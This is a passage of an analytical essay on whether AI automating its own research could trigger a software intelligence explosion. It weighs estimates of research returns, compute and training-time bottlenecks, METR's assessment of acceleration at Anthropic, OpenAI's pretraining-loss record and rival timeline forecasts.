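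Given the record of algorithms in general, an r above 1 would be unsurprising for software, even if AI moves to methods very different from today's. But we can't use that record to determine whether r for AI is 0.8 or 1.3.

Next, they adjusted r for gains the studies had missed. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains from better ways of using a trained model, which they thought might double r. They thought new abilities might double it again. Their best guess was that r is between 1 and 4 while hardware keeps growing, and they cut this to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. These adjustments are large and rest mostly on judgment, so the final range reflects their uncertainty more than any measurement.

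Progress could still be fast if r were below 1. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI software would become about 30 times as efficient in under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this gain with the yearly progress AI was making at the time from hardware and software together.

### Newer estimates from AI itself

Estimates based on AI research don't require comparing AI with chess or planning software, but they have other problems. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counted papers on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r were all above 1, and the one for language models was the highest. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the range as 1.2 to 1.9. They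 calculate that if r stayed in that range after AI took over all AI research, and nothing else held progress back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

Paper counts miss effort that spills over from other fields. For example, the transformer passes information between distant layers using a technique that owes a lot to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power after late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, compute about 3.7-fold, and the efficiency of language-model training about threefold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight because they guessed that it makes up about that share of research spending.

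Since r is a ratio of growth rates, we take the logarithms of these multiples, which are 0.85 for staff, 1.3 for compute and 1.1 for efficiency. Research inputs therefore grew by ⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85 = 1.15, and dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96.

That estimate is very close to the threshold, and reasonable changes move it to either side. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for finished models, r would be about 1.6. Counting academic research would probably raise r too, because effort outside the big companies seems to have grown more slowly. But reasoning models may have sped up progress partway through the period. If so, a single average rate would be misleading, and it would be hard to correct for that.

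In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI already contributes enough to research to sustain an acceleration. They measured capability with an index that combines many test results. By their calculation, each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on reported speedups among AI engineers, the increase is estimated at roughly 9% since coding agents appeared, and it has been rising.

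That result is about research in which people still do much of the work, so it doesn't give r after full automation. But it suggests that the feedback is too weak today and could become strong enough fairly soon.

### Experiments need hardware

Substituting E = cA assumes that research needs only AI researchers. But research also needs chips for experiments, so progress on fixed hardware could be slower than the estimates of r imply. Hanson based his prediction about self-improving algorithms on this need for chips.

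Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter. Suppose research effort is a combination of experimental compute K and labor L:

E = K^ε · L^(1 − ε)

Here ε is the percentage by which research effort rises when experimental compute rises by 1%. If K is fixed and L grows in proportion to A, then E grows only as A^(1 − ε). The condition for acceleration becomes

(1 − ε) · r > 1

With ε at about two thirds, r would have to be greater than 3. All of their estimates of r for AI are well below 3.

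The formula may still overestimate how much AI researchers could speed up progress, because it assumes that more labor can always make up for a lack of experiments. Under a different formula, limited compute could cap the speedup, however many researchers were added. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes one such case, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That would be extraordinary, but progress could not accelerate further unless something loosened the limit. How tight the limit is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, and no good estimate of that exists for AI research.

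Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the computation that experiments need. If an AI that once needed a data center can now train on a laptop, researchers can run far more experiments on the same chips. They could also learn more from each one by catching mistakes beforehand, stopping runs early and analyzing the results more thoroughly. Some kinds of research, such as finding better ways to prompt a trained model, already need little computation.

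This reply works only if small experiments are informative about large systems. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI predicted some of its properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with limited hardware that found algorithms giving frontier performance without frontier compute. But the mistake that the Chinchilla researchers corrected came partly from relying on small models.

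The most important unknown may therefore be whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data available that if experiments do have to grow, a software intelligence explosion is not possible. Hardware would be a much weaker constraint if discoveries on small models usually work on large ones. They consider the evidence mixed, so neither answer should be treated as established.

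### Training takes time

An AI researcher may think of an improvement in a minute, but training a frontier model can take three months or more. If each generation of AI requires a new three-month training run, there can be only about four generations a year, no matter how many researchers are working.

A fixed training time rules out infinite progress in finite time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that such a runaway requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero, and that larger gains in each generation aren't enough. But progress could still accelerate. If successive generations were 2, 4 and 8 times as efficient as their predecessors, the growth rate would keep rising even though each generation took three months.

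Eth and Davidson argue that training runs could also get shorter. If researchers made training 30 times as efficient, a company could use the whole gain to train a more capable model in the same time, or it could cut the training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model. If the first run took three months and each later run took 30% less time than the one before, even an endless series of runs would finish within ten months. Companies choose the length of a run partly by weighing the cost of chips against the disadvantage of waiting, and that disadvantage would become very large in a period of fast progress.

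Companies can also keep improving a model after its main training run, as they already do with reinforcement learning. It isn't clear how much these workarounds can help. Still, training time seems a weaker objection than hardware, because it mostly limits how abrupt an acceleration could be, while too little hardware for experiments could prevent one.

### Gains that depend on scale

Scale-dependent improvements could make r look higher than it would be on fixed hardware, since some of the measured gain would not exist if companies hadn't bought more chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that most gains in language models up to 2023 depended on scale, so this effect could be substantial.

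Davidson worked through an example in November 2026, using numbers he invented. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations. In 2026 it trains a better one with new algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It estimates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ gives an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times.

During a software intelligence explosion, the company could not have tripled its training compute. To measure the gain on fixed hardware, it should estimate how well the 2026 algorithms would perform with only 10²⁵ operations, and then how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match that performance. If they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the gain is 2.5-fold.

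Lowering the gain from 3.3 to 2.5 reduces r by about 24%, because r depends on the logarithm of the gain. An r of 1.9 would become about 1.4, and an r of 1.2 would become about 0.9. Davidson thinks the real correction is small, and we can't estimate its size from these invented numbers. But even a modest correction could matter, because so many estimates of r are close to 1.

He expects a smaller effect mainly because he guesses that companies compare algorithms every few months, and compute that triples in a year grows only about 1.3-fold in three months. This is a good reply to the worry about measurement, but it is less convincing as a reply to a related point that Eth and Davidson raised themselves. Growing compute may have kept giving researchers new scales to work at, each with its own easy discoveries. On fixed hardware, researchers would stop getting new scales, and returns could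 diminish faster than they ever did in the past, however often companies had compared algorithms.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes scale-dependence as part of a plausible argument for or against an intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

### Remaining human tasks and other feedback loops

If people still have to do some of the research, adding more AI systems can speed it up only to a limited extent. Suppose AI does 90% of the work almost instantly, while people do the other 10% at their usual pace. Research can then go at most ten times as fast as before. Running more copies of the same AI would not raise that limit, but an AI that could take over half of the remaining work would double it.

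*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the returns from running AI more efficiently from the returns from making AI able to do more of the tasks, and argues that a software intelligence explosion requires the smaller of the two to exceed 1. Nearly all the estimates from ordinary software concern efficiency, so even a high and reliable estimate from SAT or chess could establish only half of this condition. Ho and Whitfill make a similar point about models that count AI researchers, noting that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have had little effect on the world.

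All of these thresholds assume that hardware stays fixed, which it probably wouldn't. AI could help design better chips, and a richer economy could buy more of them. Research effort would then grow faster than software efficiency alone allows, so progress could accelerate even with r somewhat below 1.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several such loops together. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The exact date is unreliable because the model is simplified, but the result shows that an r below 1 in software would not by itself rule out an acceleration. It would make a sudden acceleration less likely,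 because chip factories and power plants take years to build.

### Measurements that would settle the question

More data like Stockfish's would help. If the true value for Stockfish is 0.83, showing that it is below 1 would require about three times as much data. But we would still not know how to convert rating points into speed, or whether AI research resembles chess programming.

AI companies could measure r much more directly. They would need to record how much compute each new method saves at several fixed scales, and how much they spend separately on people, on compute for experiments and on running AI systems that do research. Cunningham et al. and Chan et al. both ask for this breakdown. Without it, nobody can tell whether efficiency rose because a company hired more researchers or because it bought more chips.

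Records alone may not separate the effects of staff and compute if both keep growing together, as researchers and productivity did in the US economy. Ho and Whitfill therefore suggest experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress they make. If halving a team's compute cut its output by 37%, ε would be about two thirds, and r would need to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate on fixed hardware. If output fell by 13%, ε would be about 0.2 and r would need to exceed 1.25.

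Companies that already use AI agents for research could run the opposite test by giving some projects ten times as many agents but the same experimental compute. If ε is two thirds, those projects should go only about twice as fast. Repeating the test with a hundred times as many agents would show whether the benefit was levelling off. Researchers would also have to check how often improvements found on small models still work at the largest scale, which only a few companies can afford to do.

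## Checking whether the rate of progress has already changed

Human researchers made nearly all the gains in the historical records. Extending those records assumes that people will keep doing the research, which stops being true once AI does much of it. AI already contributes to work on ordinary algorithms, where a model came up with the main ideas for the linear-time spanning-tree algorithm. A forecaster should therefore check whether a past rate has changed before using it.

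### Recognizing a lasting change

Suppose an index of AI ability rises 15 points a year for several years and then rises 29 points in one year. One unusually good model might have added the extra 14 points. If so, the index will go back to rising 15 points a year and stay 14 points above the old trend. If the rate has risen to 29 points a year, the index will be 28 points above the old trend after two years and 42 after three. In the first few months, both explanations fit the data about equally well.

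The measure might also have changed. Newer tests may happen to suit the newest training methods, or the scale may exaggerate differences at the top. To check for this, a forecaster needs a second measure built differently.

Faster progress could also come from more spending. If ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace means squaring the yearly growth factor. With training compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold, so a doubled pace requires 576-fold growth. A company could reach that by increasing its training compute 96-fold in a year while its methods improve at the same rate as before. If compute still grows only fourfold, efficiency has to grow 144-fold, which is about 2.8 times its old pace on a logarithmic scale.

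Someone who tries many possible dates for a change in trend will usually find one that makes recent progress look fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reduced this risk by fitting several curves to past data and comparing how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. A new training method can therefore speed up progress even if people are still doing the research.

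### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about AI's own contribution comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

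Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. After October 2025, the index rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's tests are also becoming too easy for its models, and METR was unsure how well the scores reflect ability in messier real work.

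*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, which makes higher spending on training runs an unlikely cause. The team guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that guess. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

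In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

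A good alternative explanation for the timing is that Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company had sped up once.

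dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a one-time jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits quite well. A jump with no later change in rate fits poorly.

Anthropic's progress has therefore probably sped up, perhaps by somewhat less than a factor of two. It is less certain that AI caused most of the speedup. Late adoption of reinforcement learning could explain why the pace rose in 2025, and most of the evidence that AI is now sustaining that pace is secret.

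### OpenAI's loss record

Pretraining loss is a useful second measure because it doesn't depend on a changing set of tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's results since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reported log-perplexity, another name for this loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI measured it on text from its own code that it had kept out of training.

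GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. From scaling laws, we would normally expect a slowdown. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute removes 19% of the remaining avoidable loss, and that loss starts at 1, the first three increases remove 0.19, 0.15 and 0.12.

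However, the factor of seven depends on a very slow baseline of 0.022 a year, which averages an early drop and a long flat stretch. GPT-4 had already brought the loss down by 0.08 by early 2023, more than three years' worth of progress at that rate. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by an average of roughly 0.06 a year. The recent rate is a little under three times that, but this understates the change because the average includes the recent fall.

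OpenAI may also have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) writes that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then trained several larger models on chips it already had. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to be better than this one. That seems fair, because the timing fits and the account is plausible even if AI did little of the research.

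The data also has smaller problems. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for the change. There was also little held-out text. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

Kaplan published a similar curve for Anthropic, but at both companies loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. As a result, a forecaster who tracked only loss would have missed the acceleration in 2024.

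OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the recent rate, but roughly three years at the earlier one. However, nobody knows exactly which abilities to expect at that level. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

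Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

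Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two have equal weight in Ho and Whitfill's formula, raising research effort two- to threefold without more experiments requires 4 to 9 times as much labor (the square of the increase in effort). If experiments have two thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill guessed, it requires 8 to 27 times as much (the cube).

Research also gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, which happens sooner at a doubled pace. The number of human researchers grows at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the faster pace. Cotra estimates that after several months at this pace, Anthropic's researchers would need to be working about ten times as fast. Anthropic employees informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

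That agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because her estimate could easily be off by a factor of two and people may overrate tools they use all day. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead started from the amount of code Anthropic contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that, if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the figure predates the METR assessment by several months.

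### What AI can't yet do alone

METR judged that Anthropic's models could not yet produce major advances in the core of training on their own, though researchers saw some early signs that this might change soon.

AI that would do badly at research on its own could still speed it up a lot. If people choose the ideas and AI writes the code, runs the experiments and finds the bugs, a research team might work several times as fast.

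The division of labor between people and AI is changing quickly. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. What counts as leading a task is partly a matter of definition, but a change in definition probably doesn't fully explain so large an increase.

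### Mathematics as a preview

The clearest change of rate is outside AI research. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the past six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any single year of that period was four, so the recent annual rate of 64 is 16 times the previous record and more than 60 times the earlier average. In November, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

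No plausible change in how people count could produce a difference that large. The rate can't last, because this list would run out of problems in about a year, but that is only weak evidence about mathematics as a whole.

Counterexamples can be easier to find than proofs of general statements, but they made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found a similar share, 21%, in the 372 results OpenAI released in October. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems and made progress on about 9% of them, including the 6% or so it fully solved. The computation for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

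Patel thinks the same thing will happen in AI research. He accepts Ord's point that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful new questions or find new fields of mathematics. But he argues that this matters less in AI research, where companies mostly want methods that work rather than theory for its own sake. He thinks a persistent system that knows many fields could find many such methods by combining existing ideas. His example is the transformer, which was introduced in 2017. Many researchers already knew about attention, its central technique, and an AI researcher he knows thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

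This argument works well for generating ideas but less well for testing them. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply, whereas a new training method may need a large experiment to show whether it works. At $1,000 each, 4,000 attempts cost $4 million, but they would cost $4 billion if each needed a million-dollar training run. The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence that AI can solve well-defined research problems, and they apply best to research that small experiments can settle. They are much weaker evidence about methods that show their value only at the largest scale.

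### Three forecasts and the assumption that divides them

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply after METR's assessment. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as otherwise. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to human-level AI, will arrive before 2028.

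They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment, with no further acceleration, gave a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. Their existing model, restricted to simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, gave a median of February 2027.

These methods are less independent than they look, because several rely on the same assessment or on trends at the same company. Under even the group's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, a speedup this large by November had less than a 4% chance. If METR's finding was five times as likely with a speedup that large as with a smaller one, a forecaster who fully trusted the 4% figure should have raised it to only about 17%. The group raised its estimate much further because it decided that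 its model had been wrong. That is reasonable, but the group has not yet established what was wrong with the model.

Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months. He expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field to follow by 2030, perhaps as early as next year. The mathematical results influenced him a lot. His forecast assumes that automated research will fit a great deal of progress into one year.

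Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that AI's role in improving itself will lead to runaway acceleration. He agrees that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, but he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that progress gets harder, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. His claim that there were no signs of runaway acceleration is weaker now, because he made it in September, before METR's assessment and OpenAI's loss record. His other arguments don't depend on the pace staying constant.

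These forecasters disagree most about whether, without faster growth in compute, each gain in AI's ability will add enough research to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next gain, that is, whether r exceeds 1 once we allow for the need for experiments. The table, which gives progress in years at the old rate, shows that a doubled pace doesn't tell us whether it does.

| What happens to the pace | After one year | After two years | Time to make eight years of progress |
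|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled for six months, then normal | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 years |
| Doubled permanently | 2 | 4 | 4 years |
| Doubled, then 50% faster every six months | 2.5 | 8.1 | 2 years |

After one year the three paths would be hard to tell apart with noisy data, but they lead to very different dates.

The data from Anthropic don't yet show that the loop sustains itself. Anthropic's index has recently risen about 29 points a year. If AI's boost to research labor grew from almost nothing to tenfold over that year, it grew about 8% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a self-sustaining acceleration would need at least 15% per point. The comparison is rough, because the two indexes may have somewhat different scales. The 8% is also an average over the year, and Lifland and colleagues argue that each point has recently been adding more than the one before. If the boost was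 still only 1.5-fold halfway through the year, it then grew about 14% per point, close to the required 15%. Either figure suggests a smaller shortfall than Naam's.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards an earlier date for fully automated AI research, because AI is better at research than he had realized and is improving faster. He moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. He thinks a twofold speedup without an obvious shortage of compute rules out the most pessimistic views about how much compute for experiments limits progress, but that a shortage could still hold progress back later. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far. The AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman researcher may also hold without any further acceleration, while its estimate of the chance that all white-collar work is automated before 2028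 depends much more on AI speeding up AI research.

### Measurements to watch

Several measurements could distinguish between these views during 2027. The thresholds below are judgment calls, and one result should change a forecast less than two or three results that agree.

| Measurement | Result that favors earlier dates | Result that favors later dates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | The gap above the pre-2025 trend widens faster with each new model | The gap stops growing |
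| The same index for all developers | The acceleration rises from 1.4 times towards 2 | It falls back towards 1 |
| OpenAI's loss on the same held-out text | Below 0.70 by mid-2027, without faster growth in training compute | Still around 0.75 by mid-2027 |
| What AI can do alone in training new models | It produces major advances without people | It still needs people for major advances |
| Efficiency gains at a fixed training budget | They speed up while compute for experiments grows no faster | They slow down when growth in compute slows |
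| AI's boost to research labor per index point | Above 15% and rising | Well below 15% and flat |
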